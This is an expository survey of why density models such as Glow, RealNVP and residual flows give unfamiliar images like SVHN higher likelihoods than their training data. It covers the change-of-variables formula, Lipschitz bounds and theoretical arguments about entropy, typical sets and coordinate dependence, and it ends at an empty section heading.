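# Invertibility, Lipschitz bounds and out-of-distribution detection in density models

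## How a density model scores unfamiliar inputs, and where architecture enters

A density model assigns a probability density to every possible input of some kind, such as every colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The density it assigns to an input is that input's likelihood, which papers usually report as a logarithm. Training raises the likelihood of the training examples, and because total probability must stay at one, density has to fall elsewhere. This suggests a simple test for unfamiliar data, in which a new input with a low likelihood is treated as coming from a different source than the training set. Researchers call inputs from the training source in-distribution and all others out-of-distribution (OOD), and the test is known as OOD detection. Christopher Bishop proposed a similar test in 1994 to keep neural networks from making confident predictions on inputs unlike their training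 data.

The test fails on images, mostly in the same direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. This failure is called likelihood inversion. Some researchers have responded by computing a different score from the same model. Others have restricted the architecture, on the theory that the wrong ranking comes from what the network can do too easily. Judging the second response requires knowing how these models compute a likelihood.

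### Thresholds, AUROC and bits per dimension

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes the basic detector, which flags any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. The user chooses the threshold from held-out in-distribution data, for example the likelihood that 5% of those images fall below, and so accepts a 5% false-alarm rate.

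Results then depend on the threshold, which makes papers hard to compare, so most of them report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret the area under it as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With likelihood as the score and in-distribution images as the positives, 100% means perfect separation and 50% means guessing. An AUROC of 6% means that a random familiar image has a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one about 6% of the time.

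Likelihoods are usually reported in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the input. A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072 values. As *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the score is roughly the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value. Raw pixels take 8 bits per colour value, and a model that spread its density evenly over all pixel values would also score 8. Lower scores are better on familiar data, and the detector relies on unfamiliar data scoring higher.

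Pixel values are whole numbers, but these models assign densities over continuous space, so a model could reach any likelihood by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the standard remedy, which is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. It shows that the average log-likelihood on the noisy images is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a proper discrete model on the original images, so narrow spikes can no longer raise the likelihood without limit.

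### The change-of-variables formula

A normalizing flow is a density model that uses an invertible map f to send each data point x to a point z = f(x) in a latent space of the same dimension. The modeller chooses a simple density p(z) on that space, nearly always a standard Gaussian. Together, p(z) and f determine the density of the data, because f conserves probability.

Take a single dimension and a very short interval of width dx around x. The map carries it to an interval around z of width |f′(x)| dx. Both intervals must hold the same probability, so

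p(x) dx = p(z) |f′(x)| dx,

and cancelling dx and taking logarithms gives log p(x) = log p(z) + log |f′(x)|. In many dimensions the interval becomes a small box. The factor by which the map changes the box's volume is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of all partial derivatives of f at x. So the general formula is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|.

The first part is the latent term and the second is the volume term. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) give the same derivation in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, but with the map running from latent space to data, which flips the sign of the volume term. They also note that determinants multiply when maps are chained. Their logarithms add, so the volume term of a deep flow is the sum of the volume terms of its layers.

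Suppose f(x) = 2x with a standard Gaussian latent. The point x = 0.5 maps to z = 1, where the latent term is −1.419. The map stretches space by a factor of 2 everywhere, so the volume term is log 2 = 0.693 and the log-likelihood is −0.726. With f(x) = x/2, the same point maps to z = 0.25. The latent term rises to −0.950, but the volume term is −0.693, so the total falls to −1.643. Stretching gives a higher likelihood near the centre but a much lower one far out. At x = 3, the log-likelihood is −18.2 under the doubling map and −2.7 under the halving map. Maximum-likelihood training balances these effects by stretching space where the data are dense, as long as the stretched points do not land too far out in the Gaussian.

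A scaling map adds the same volume term to every input, so that term cannot change which of two inputs scores higher, but it can if the stretch varies between inputs. Suppose a map leaves the interval from −1 to 1 alone and stretches everything outside it by 4 (ignoring the kinks). The centre x = 0 scores −0.919. The point x = 1.1 maps to z = 1.4, where the latent term is lower, at −1.899, but the stretch adds log 4 = 1.386. Its total is −0.513, which is higher than the centre's score even though the point is further from the Gaussian's centre. Much of the argument over architecture concerns whether something like this happens with images.

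In principle, a flow can represent nearly any density. Papamakarios and colleagues prove that if a density is positive everywhere and its conditional distributions are smooth, some invertible map turns it into a uniform distribution on a cube, and so into a Gaussian or any other well-behaved base. In practice, the number of operations needed to compute the Jacobian determinant generally grows with the cube of the dimension. For 3072 values, that is on the order of 30 billion operations per layer per image. Working flows therefore use layers whose determinants are easy to compute, and every such design limits what a single layer can do.

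### Coupling layers

The most common cheap layer is the affine coupling layer, which Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, made the basis of their RealNVP model. A mask splits the input into a part the layer leaves alone, x_id, and a part it changes, x_change. A neural network reads x_id and produces a log-scale s and a shift t for each value in the other part. The layer outputs

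y_id = x_id,  y_change = x_change · exp(s(x_id)) + t(x_id).

This transformation is easy to invert because the output still contains x_id. One can run the same network on x_id to recover s and t, then subtract the shift and divide by the scale. This doesn't require inverting the network, so the network can be as complicated as the designer likes. The Jacobian is triangular because no changed value depends on any other changed value, and its log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s.

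Suppose x = (1, 3), and the network takes the first value, 1, and returns a scale of 2 and a shift of −5. The output is (1, 2·3 − 5) = (1, 1), the volume term is log 2, and inversion recovers the second value as (1 + 5)/2 = 3.

Each coupling layer leaves half the input unchanged, so a flow stacks many layers and swaps the roles of the two halves. For images, Dinh and colleagues used a checkerboard mask, which assigns alternating pixels to the two halves, and a channel-wise mask, which splits the channels after a reshaping step moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels. Glow, the 2018 flow by Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal used in most of the experiments, keeps the coupling layers and mixes the channels between layers with a learned invertible matrix, a 1×1 convolution.

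### Lipschitz constants and the invertible residual block

The second main construction limits how much a layer can stretch distances. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L |a − b| holds for every pair of inputs. A map is bi-Lipschitz if both it and its inverse have a finite Lipschitz constant, which bounds the factor by which it can stretch or shrink the distance between any two points. For example, the slope of f(x) = 2x + sin x stays between 1 and 3, so its Lipschitz constant is 3 and its inverse's is 1. An invertible function need not be bi-Lipschitz. The function x³ is invertible on the whole real line, but its slope grows without limit for large x and drops to zero at the origin, where the inverse becomes infinitely steep.

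Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, used a Lipschitz bound to make an ordinary network design invertible. A residual block computes F(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small neural network. They proved that F is invertible whenever the Lipschitz constant L of g is below one. Two different inputs a and b cannot then have the same output, because a − b would have to equal g(b) − g(a), and the difference between g's outputs is always smaller than the difference between its inputs. The argument fails at L = 1. For example, if g(x) = −x, the block sends every input to 0.

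The inverse has no formula, but a simple iteration finds it by starting from the output y and repeatedly replacing the current guess x with y − g(x). For g(x) = x/2 and y = 3, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching the true answer, 2, with the error halving each time. A smaller L makes convergence faster. The block is also bi-Lipschitz by construction, with a constant of at most 1 + L forwards and 1/(1 − L) backwards, or 1.5 and 2 for L = 0.5. Behrmann and colleagues point out that coupling layers have no such guarantee.

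Invertible Residual Networks uses spectral normalization to keep L, the Lipschitz constant of the residual branch g, below one, rescaling the weights of each linear layer by an estimate of its largest singular value. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so the rescaling does not strictly guarantee the bound, and the paper recommends checking the exact singular values after training. The volume term, the log-determinant of the block's Jacobian, is also hard to compute, because every output of a residual block may depend on every input and the Jacobian is not triangular. The paper writes the log-determinant as an infinite series in powers of the Jacobian of g, estimates each term with random vectors and truncates the series. Five to ten terms kept the resulting bias under 0.001 bits per dimension, and a 2019 successor, Residual Flow, removed it. In both of these invertible residual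 flows, the limit on g also bounds the volume term.

### The original failure

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow small enough for one graphics processor on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then scored test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers of the same size. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images averaged 2.389, where lower means more likely. Over the 3,072 values in each image, this gap of about one bit gives house numbers an average log-likelihood some 3,300 bits higher than that of CIFAR-10 test images. A second Glow, trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), gave 2.958 on its own test images and 1.833 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

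Poor fitting does not explain this. The training images scored about the same as the test images (3.386 for CIFAR-10), and histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards high likelihood, so the gap was not due to a few odd images. SVHN had the higher likelihood at every stage of training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glows left the gap nearly unchanged. A Glow trained on SVHN itself reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, about a third of a bit better than the CIFAR-10 model.

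The inversion disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST, as a detector should. The visually simpler dataset seems to get the higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model gave a uniformly grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher likelihood than any photograph received. It gave random noise 15.773, about twice the 8 bits needed to store each raw value. Low likelihood would therefore flag the noise as unfamiliar, but not the grey image.

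The problem is not limited to flows. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same shift on both dataset pairs with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model.

- A variational autoencoder generates data by drawing a latent vector from a simple distribution and passing it through a decoder network, while a second network estimates which latent vectors could have produced a given input. Its exact likelihood would require an integral over all latent vectors, so it normally supplies only a lower bound.
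- An autoregressive model writes the probability of an image as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each pixel value given the values before it in a fixed order. This gives an exact likelihood without any latent space or invertible map, at the price of generating images one value at a time.

To measure the failure in terms of detection, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP and Glow on five datasets and tested each model on the others of the same format, adding notMNIST (letters in various typefaces) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). The table gives the AUROC in percent.

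| Trained on | Tested against | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 72.1 | 80.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99 | 99.96 |

Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 6 would raise its AUROC to 94, but the user would have to know in advance that the unfamiliar images will be simpler than the training set. The same reversal would lower the SVHN models from about 99 to about 1, and it would not help the CIFAR-10 models against CelebA, which are close to chance either way.

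These models are old, but the result has held up on newer runs, with one exception. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, retrained both constructions and got an AUROC of 8.1 for Glow and 2.6 for Residual Flow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. FashionMNIST against MNIST did not invert, at 73.6 for Glow and 88.0 for Residual Flow. They had enlarged the grey images to 32 by 32 and copied the single channel three times, and their networks also differed from the earlier ones, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The difference does suggest that this pair is more sensitive to the set-up than CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also report wrongly high likelihoods for OOD samples in speech-synthesis models, using flows that define the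 map through a differential equation.

### Where architecture enters

Most proposed remedies keep the model's density unchanged and change how one interprets it. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the main ones, including dividing by the likelihood from a second model, correcting for how well the image compresses, and testing whether a likelihood is typical for the training data instead of merely high.

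Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of a second, and the two separated cleanly, including when the pair was CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The network could therefore tell the datasets apart, but ordinary training did not lead it to do so. The separation did not carry over to other data, as a flow trained to lower the likelihood of SVHN still gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. This is not a practical fix, since nobody can list every kind of unfamiliar image beforehand. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the likelihood ranking depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If they are right, changing the architecture could change the ranking even with the same data and objective.

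Researchers have tried restricting flow models in several ways. They can make the volume term the same for every input, as in the constant-volume Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues tested. They can change the masks of the coupling layers or put a bottleneck in their networks, so that each layer has less information to work with. They can also bound the Lipschitz constant, as invertible residual flows do. Each restriction limits the model, and bits per dimension on ordinary test data roughly measure how much fit is lost. For a sense of scale, Dinh and colleagues reported that RealNVP reached 3.49 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, while the autoregressive PixelRNN, which needs no invertible map, reached a better 3.00. It remains open which of these restrictions, if any, would make a model assign lower likelihood to house numbers than to photographs, and how much they would worsen its fit to its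 own data.

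## Proofs that density alone does not define what is unfamiliar

Some limits on using likelihood to detect out-of-distribution data hold for any architecture. Researchers proved most of the results below between 2019 and 2021, but they disagree about how much of the failure on images comes from likelihood itself and how much from badly estimated models. This matters for architecture because restricting the network can fix only estimation errors.

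### Moving probability without changing the training likelihood

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood on a finite dataset does not determine the density at points outside that dataset. Given any bounded density p, a finite training set and a finite set of other points, they show that for any number c there is a density p′ that equals p at every training point and is at least c at each of the other points.

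The proof moves probability around. Draw a small ball around each training point. The probability inside these balls is at most u times their total volume, so shrinking them brings it below one half. Keep p as it is inside the balls, remove all the probability outside them, and pack it into tiny balls around the other points. At least half of the total is available for this, so if the new balls have a combined volume of at most 1/(2c), the density in them is at least c. Everywhere else p′ is zero, and the total is still one. (The two sets of balls must not overlap, which small enough radii ensure.)

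For example, let p be uniform between 0 and 10, so that its density is 0.1, and let the training points be 2, 5 and 7. A second distribution can keep this density on intervals of width 0.2 around the training points, which hold a probability of 0.06, and put the other 0.94 in an interval of width 0.01 around the point 9. Its density there is 94, which is 940 times the density at the training points, and the likelihood of the training points is the same under both distributions.

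This p′ gives zero density to almost every new image from the training source, so it would fail a held-out test. The proposition is therefore about the training objective and has little bearing on models that also generalize. However, a milder version of the same construction, described below, does pass a held-out test.

Kirichenko and colleagues imagine two densities for a model of celebrity portraits. One covers portraits, including noisy or slightly brightened ones. The other covers every smooth, structured image, including house numbers, but leaves out the noisy portraits. If both are uniform over regions of equal volume, they give the training set exactly the same likelihood. The training objective then doesn't favor either density, so which one the model learns depends on the inductive bias of its architecture and training.

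*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) comes close to testing directly whether a model's architecture determines what the training data leave open. In one experiment, Glow was trained on a single CIFAR-10 image, the one to which a fully trained Glow gave the lowest density. Training on one image leaves the densities of other images almost entirely undetermined. Yet at two checkpoints the model ranked unseen test images by density much as the fully trained model did, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. A Glow with random weights reached 0.48, while the autoregressive PixelCNN++, trained on the same single image, reached only 0.13. The architecture therefore seems to determine much of what the data leave open, and different architectures do so differently.

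Architecture could limit this argument more than the others here. A network that cannot represent p′ cannot learn it, and a bi-Lipschitz flow, for example, cannot produce arbitrarily high densities. But the proposition gives no reason to expect that the densities a restricted network can still represent would be lower for house numbers than for photographs.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that ranking inputs by density has no fixed meaning, even if the model's density equals the true density of the data. They propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a good detector's result for an object should not depend on which invertible coordinates describe it. For example, re-encoding a photograph without losing information should not change whether it counts as an anomaly.

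Density breaks this principle because, by the change-of-variables formula, the density of z = f(x) is p(x) divided by |det J(x)|. It is lower than p(x) where f spreads points apart and higher where f pushes them together.

A hypothetical workshop makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The side length x has density 2x, so large cubes are more common. We can describe the same cubes by side length, face area or volume. The table compares a cube of side 0.4 with one of side 0.8.

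| Coordinate | Density as a function of x | Cube of side 0.4 | Cube of side 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 2x | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Face area, x² | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volume, x³ | 2/(3x) | 1.67 | 0.83 |

A perfect model of side lengths gives the small cube a lower likelihood than the large one. A perfect model of volumes gives the large cube the lower likelihood, and a perfect model of face areas gives both the same likelihood. All three models describe the same workshop, where 9% of cubes have sides between 0.4 and 0.5 metres.

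The example generalizes. Le Lan and Dinh take any density p that is positive throughout a convex region and any continuous score s that stays above some positive number. They show that an invertible map exists after which the density at each point equals its score, so a change of coordinates can produce any ranking that such a score defines. The map changes only the last coordinate, replacing it with the integral of p/s along that coordinate. This stretches space by a factor of p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. For the cubes, p = 2x and s = 2/(3x), so the integral is x³, the volume.

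Requiring the new coordinates to follow the same distribution as the old ones, for example a standard Gaussian, does not rule this out in two or more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh first map the data to a uniform distribution. They then rotate a small disc containing two chosen points, one familiar and one an outlier. The rotation is half a turn at the radius of these points and falls to zero at the disc's edge. Finally, they undo the first map. The overall distribution is unchanged, but the two points have swapped places and densities.

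Le Lan and Dinh show that the problem also arises with ordinary pixel values, not just contrived coordinates. In their example, nearly all pixels are close to black, spread evenly over a range of 10 in each of three colour channels, which is a volume of 1,000. About one pixel in a thousand is white and falls in a cube of volume 1. White and black then have the same density of about 0.001, because white is a thousand times rarer but also a thousand times more concentrated. The pixels with the lowest density are a dark grey that looks almost black, whereas a person would pick out the white ones as unusual.

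The architecture of a perfect model therefore doesn't affect how it ranks images. A flow reports the density in pixel coordinates whatever latent space it learns, so two flows that both reach the true density rank every pair of images the same way. Changing the input representation or comparing with a second density can still change the ranking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues for comparison because, by Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio between its density under the OOD source and its density under the training source. The stretching factor cancels in this ratio. If the workshop is compared with one whose side lengths are uniform, the ratio of the two densities is 2x in all three rows of the table.

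Detecting unfamiliar data requires an assumption about what they look like. A plain likelihood threshold makes this assumption implicitly. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop had already interpreted it as a threshold on the ratio to a uniform density, which amounts to assuming that unfamiliar images are spread evenly over pixel space. That assumption is false for images of house numbers.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that any score computed from a single input does no better than guessing against some other distributions, provided that different inputs can share a score. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution. For example, moving every sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian to the diagonal line, at the same distance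 from the centre, turns a round cloud into a line. The densities of the moved samples under the Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as before, so the AUROC is 50%.

### The entropy of the unfamiliar data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, keep the coordinates fixed and study average likelihoods. Here P is the training source, Q is the unfamiliar source and M is the model. The entropy H(P) is the average of −log p(x) over data from P, and it is low when the data are concentrated in a small region. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖M), the average of log p(x) − log m(x) over the same data, is zero when the model matches P exactly and positive otherwise.

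Adding these two definitions shows that the average log-likelihood of familiar data is −KL(P‖M) − H(P). The same holds for Q, so the gap between the averages is

E_P[log m] − E_Q[log m] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

A detector needs this gap to be positive. Training reduces KL(P‖M) but cannot change the entropies, which are properties of the data. Even a perfect model gives Q a higher average log-density than P if the entropy of Q is lower than the entropy of P by more than KL(Q‖M).

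Suppose an input has 3,072 independent values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image. In familiar inputs each value follows a standard Gaussian, and the model is exactly right. In unfamiliar inputs each value has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. For each value, in natural-log units:

- KL(Q‖M) = 1.808 and KL(P‖M) = 0
- H(Q) = −0.884 and H(P) = 1.419
- the gap is 1.808 − 0 − 0.884 − 1.419 = −0.495

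Over the whole input, the unfamiliar data have a log-likelihood about 1,521 higher on average. Many individual pairs could still be ranked correctly, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. They show that the unfamiliar input in a pair scores higher with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the average gap and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. In this example, the probability is at least 99.9%. With ten input values instead of 3,072, the guarantee drops to about 80%, and with one it disappears.

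Under the perfect model, low-entropy unfamiliar data get a higher average density than familiar data only if they lie where the model's density is already high. If the unfamiliar values cluster around a mean m instead of 0, KL(Q‖M) increases by m²/2 per value, and the gap becomes positive once m exceeds about 1.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue from the look of the images that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN, but they leave the measurement to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The scores from the original Glow experiments give partial bounds. A model's bits per dimension equal the entropy of the data plus the model's divergence from the data, so any model's score is an upper limit on the entropy. On SVHN, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored a third of a bit per dimension worse than the one trained on SVHN. At least that much of its score, or about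 1,000 bits per image, must therefore be divergence. The divergence makes SVHN look less likely to the CIFAR-10 model, as it should, but not by enough to rank SVHN below CIFAR-10.

The same reasoning shows that Glow is far from a perfect model of its own data. PixelRNN beat it on CIFAR-10 by 0.46 bits per dimension, so at least that much of Glow's score is misfit. It is unknown how much of the rest is entropy, since a better model could always lower the upper bound on entropy. The entropy account shows that inversion can happen with a perfect model, but it does not establish that entropy caused the inversion in Glow.

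Results on tabular data fit the role that dimension plays in the argument. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow's likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. They counted a failure only when most of the 13 competing detectors did clearly better, and such failures were rare. The flow had the highest mean AUROC of all the methods, at 85.8. They attribute these results to the data's lower dimension and weaker correlations between features.

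The decomposition also implies that architecture can affect the gap only through the two divergences, because no design can change H(P) or H(Q). Kim and Yoon do raise the entropy of the inputs, but by adding noise. Restricting the network can reduce the fit to the training source, which makes the gap worse. It could help by making the model put less density on unfamiliar data, which raises KL(Q‖M). Ordinary training uses no samples from Q, so only the model's inductive bias and the requirement that total probability equal one affect that term.

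### Typical sets or estimation error

The formula assumes that KL(Q‖M) is finite. If house numbers had zero probability under the true CIFAR-10 source and the model were perfect, KL(Q‖M) would be infinite, and house numbers would score infinitely low. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that, since nobody observes such scores, poor fit may be part of the problem. The main dispute in this literature is over how much of the problem poor fit explains.

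One view is that a detector should look for typical inputs rather than high-density ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the typical set, which contains the inputs whose −log density is within a small margin of the entropy. In high dimensions nearly every sample falls in this set, but the points of highest density may lie outside it. In the Gaussian example above, familiar inputs lie in a thin shell about √3072 ≈ 55 from the centre, while the unfamiliar ones lie about 5.5 from it. The model gives the inner points a higher density but almost never generates one, because the inner region has so little volume.

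Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of house numbers under a model of CIFAR-10, which gives them high likelihoods but never produces them as samples. They propose flagging inputs whose likelihood is too far above or below the training average. The test caught several of the known failures, but how well it worked on the same pair of datasets varied greatly from one model to another.

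Zhang and colleagues reply that this account requires house numbers to lie within the support of the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the region where its density is above zero. They find this implausible because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples. If the supports are disjoint, the true density of a house number is zero, and a perfect model ranks every CIFAR-10 image above every house number. A change of coordinates preserves this ranking because a density of zero stays zero. In that case, high likelihoods for house numbers must come from estimation error in the model.

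They also regard the typical set as an arbitrary definition of what is familiar. In 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the all-heads sequence falls outside the typical set, whose members have close to 75 heads. Yet it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, so small size and high probability cannot be what makes the typical set special. The two-sided test also fails on the Gaussian samples moved to the diagonal, for the same reason that the plain likelihood does.

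The error that Zhang and colleagues have in mind can be extremely small. Let P be uniform over a million items and Q uniform over 100 others. Suppose a model takes one ten-thousandth of the total probability from P's items and spreads it evenly over Q's. Every unfamiliar item is then slightly more probable than every familiar one, which inverts the ranking. The average negative log-likelihood on familiar data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156, a difference too small for any realistic held-out test to detect. This is the milder version of Kirichenko and colleagues' construction.

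The Glow scores suggest how small the error could be in the real case. If SVHN images fill a region whose size is roughly 2 to the power of their entropy, the bounds above imply that the CIFAR-10 model gives that whole region a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. This rough estimate ignores the spread of likelihoods within SVHN, but it explains why the model never generates a house number. It also means that removing the error would improve the fit to CIFAR-10 by an amount too small to measure. Zhang and colleagues say that a better model could correct the failure, but the improvement that corrects it would hardly show in bits per dimension.

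Le Lan and Dinh question the assumption that the two datasets have disjoint supports, which Zhang and colleagues themselves call untestable. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere in pixel space, so the supports overlap. (The uniform noise used to train flows does not have this effect, since it keeps each image within its own unit cube.) Le Lan and Dinh advise scepticism about disjoint supports because intuition about density is unreliable in high dimensions. But with a little Gaussian noise, the true density of a house number would still be extremely small, so the objection weakens Zhang and colleagues' proof more than their conclusion.

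Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) combine parts of both positions in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They agree that the model is wrong about the unfamiliar region, and they explain why the mistake involves so little probability. For example, a three-dimensional model might consist of two Gaussian clouds. The familiar cloud is a sheet, with width 1 in two directions and 0.0005 in the third. The unfamiliar cloud is a thread, with width 1 in one direction and 0.0005 in the other two. Even if the thread receives only a thousandth of the probability, the density at its centre is about twice that at the sheet's centre. Simpler data occupy fewer dimensions and so less volume, which lets a model give them high density with almost no probability. This is why the inversion appears when a model trained on complex data is tested on simpler unfamiliar data. To explain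 why the misplaced density falls on house numbers in particular, Kamkari and colleagues draw on the work of Kirichenko and colleagues, in which convolutional flows favour any image with the right local pixel patterns.

Another finding counts against a simple version of the typical-set view. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) report in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that the estimated probability of an image varies significantly with its content, whereas density is nearly constant on a Gaussian shell. If familiar photographs differ widely in likelihood, a two-sided test needs wide margins, and many unfamiliar images will fall inside them. The dispute is still open, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists both explanations.

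On the estimation-error view, the architecture should lead training to a different one of the many solutions that fit almost equally well. Zhang and colleagues checked that such solutions exist by applying Kirichenko and colleagues' two-dataset training to PixelCNN++, with FashionMNIST as the familiar data and MNIST as the unfamiliar. The AUROC rose from 9.7 under ordinary training to 100, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell from −1550 to −1562, a loss of less than 1%. They attribute ordinary training's failure to find such a solution to the combination of architecture and maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood penalizes a model severely for giving familiar data too little density, but hardly at all for leaving a trace of probability elsewhere. A restricted architecture would have to remove that trace without the model seeing any unfamiliar images in training.

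## Proofs of what a Lipschitz bound does to a density model

A flow with bounded Lipschitz constants can stretch and shrink space only so much, which caps the likelihood it can give to any input. The bound might therefore prevent likelihood inversion without training the model on unfamiliar images. But the same cap keeps the flow from fitting some distributions. Both effects depend on the same pair of constants, so one can check whether a bound tight enough to help detect out-of-distribution inputs still lets the flow model photographs.

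Below, F maps data to the latent space, L1 and L2 are the Lipschitz constants of F and its inverse, and d is the number of input values.

### How far the volume term can vary

Near any point, F lengthens distances by a factor of at most L1 and shortens them by a factor of at most L2. Its Jacobian J(x) therefore stretches each of d perpendicular directions by a factor between 1/L2 and L1. The absolute determinant is the product of these d factors, so

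L2^(−d) ≤ |det J(x)| ≤ L1^d.

Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows*, state this bound for flows in general. Liao and He (2021), in *Jacobian Determinant of Normalizing Flows*, derive the upper bound from Hadamard's inequality, by which a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the matrix's columns. For example, a map that doubles one coordinate and halves the other has L1 = L2 = 2 and a determinant of 1, which is within the permitted range of 1/4 to 4.

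The consequences for ranking images follow from short, elementary calculations that do not come from a paper. After taking base-2 logarithms and dividing by d, the volume term lies between −log2 L2 and log2 L1 bits per dimension. This term can therefore differ between two inputs by at most log2(L1·L2) bits per dimension. Only the product matters, because rescaling all the pixel values divides one constant by a factor and multiplies the other by the same factor.

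The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 assigned SVHN a log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10 test images. If the volume term alone causes such a gap, log2(L1·L2) must be at least 1.075, so L1·L2 must be at least about 2.1. This applies to their Glow because their histograms show slightly lower latent terms for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so the volume term had to account for slightly more than the whole gap.

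A flow with a product below 2.1 cannot fail in quite that way, but it can still invert the ranking through the latent term. In a well-scaled flow, a familiar input maps to a point at a squared distance of about d from the latent centre, so its latent term is lower than at the centre by d/2 nats (natural-log units), or 0.72 bits per dimension. An unfamiliar image that maps near the centre can therefore score up to 0.72 bits per dimension higher than a familiar one, even if the volume term is constant. A gap of 1.075 bits would then need only 0.35 bits from the volume term, which a product of 1.28 allows. No Lipschitz bound rules out smaller inversions. A tight bound also limits how much the volume term can lower an unfamiliar image's score.

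Real residual flows allow far more variation than this. Behrmann and colleagues proved that one residual block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L forwards and 1/(1 − L) backwards, and these bounds multiply over successive blocks. With ten blocks and L = 0.9, L1 can reach 1.9^10, or about 613, and L2 can reach 10^10. The volume term can then differ between two inputs by up to log2 of (1.9/0.1)^10, or about 42 bits per dimension, which is 40 times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Even one such block allows a difference of 4.2 bits. Keeping ten blocks within the 1.075-bit gap would require an L of at most 0.037 in each, which would make each block nearly the identity map.

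These figures are upper bounds, and a trained flow may stay far below them. They show that the Lipschitz constraint on a typical residual flow does not rule out inversion, and the Residual Flow that Kim and Yoon retrained on CIFAR-10 did rank SVHN above CIFAR-10.

### Inputs far from the data

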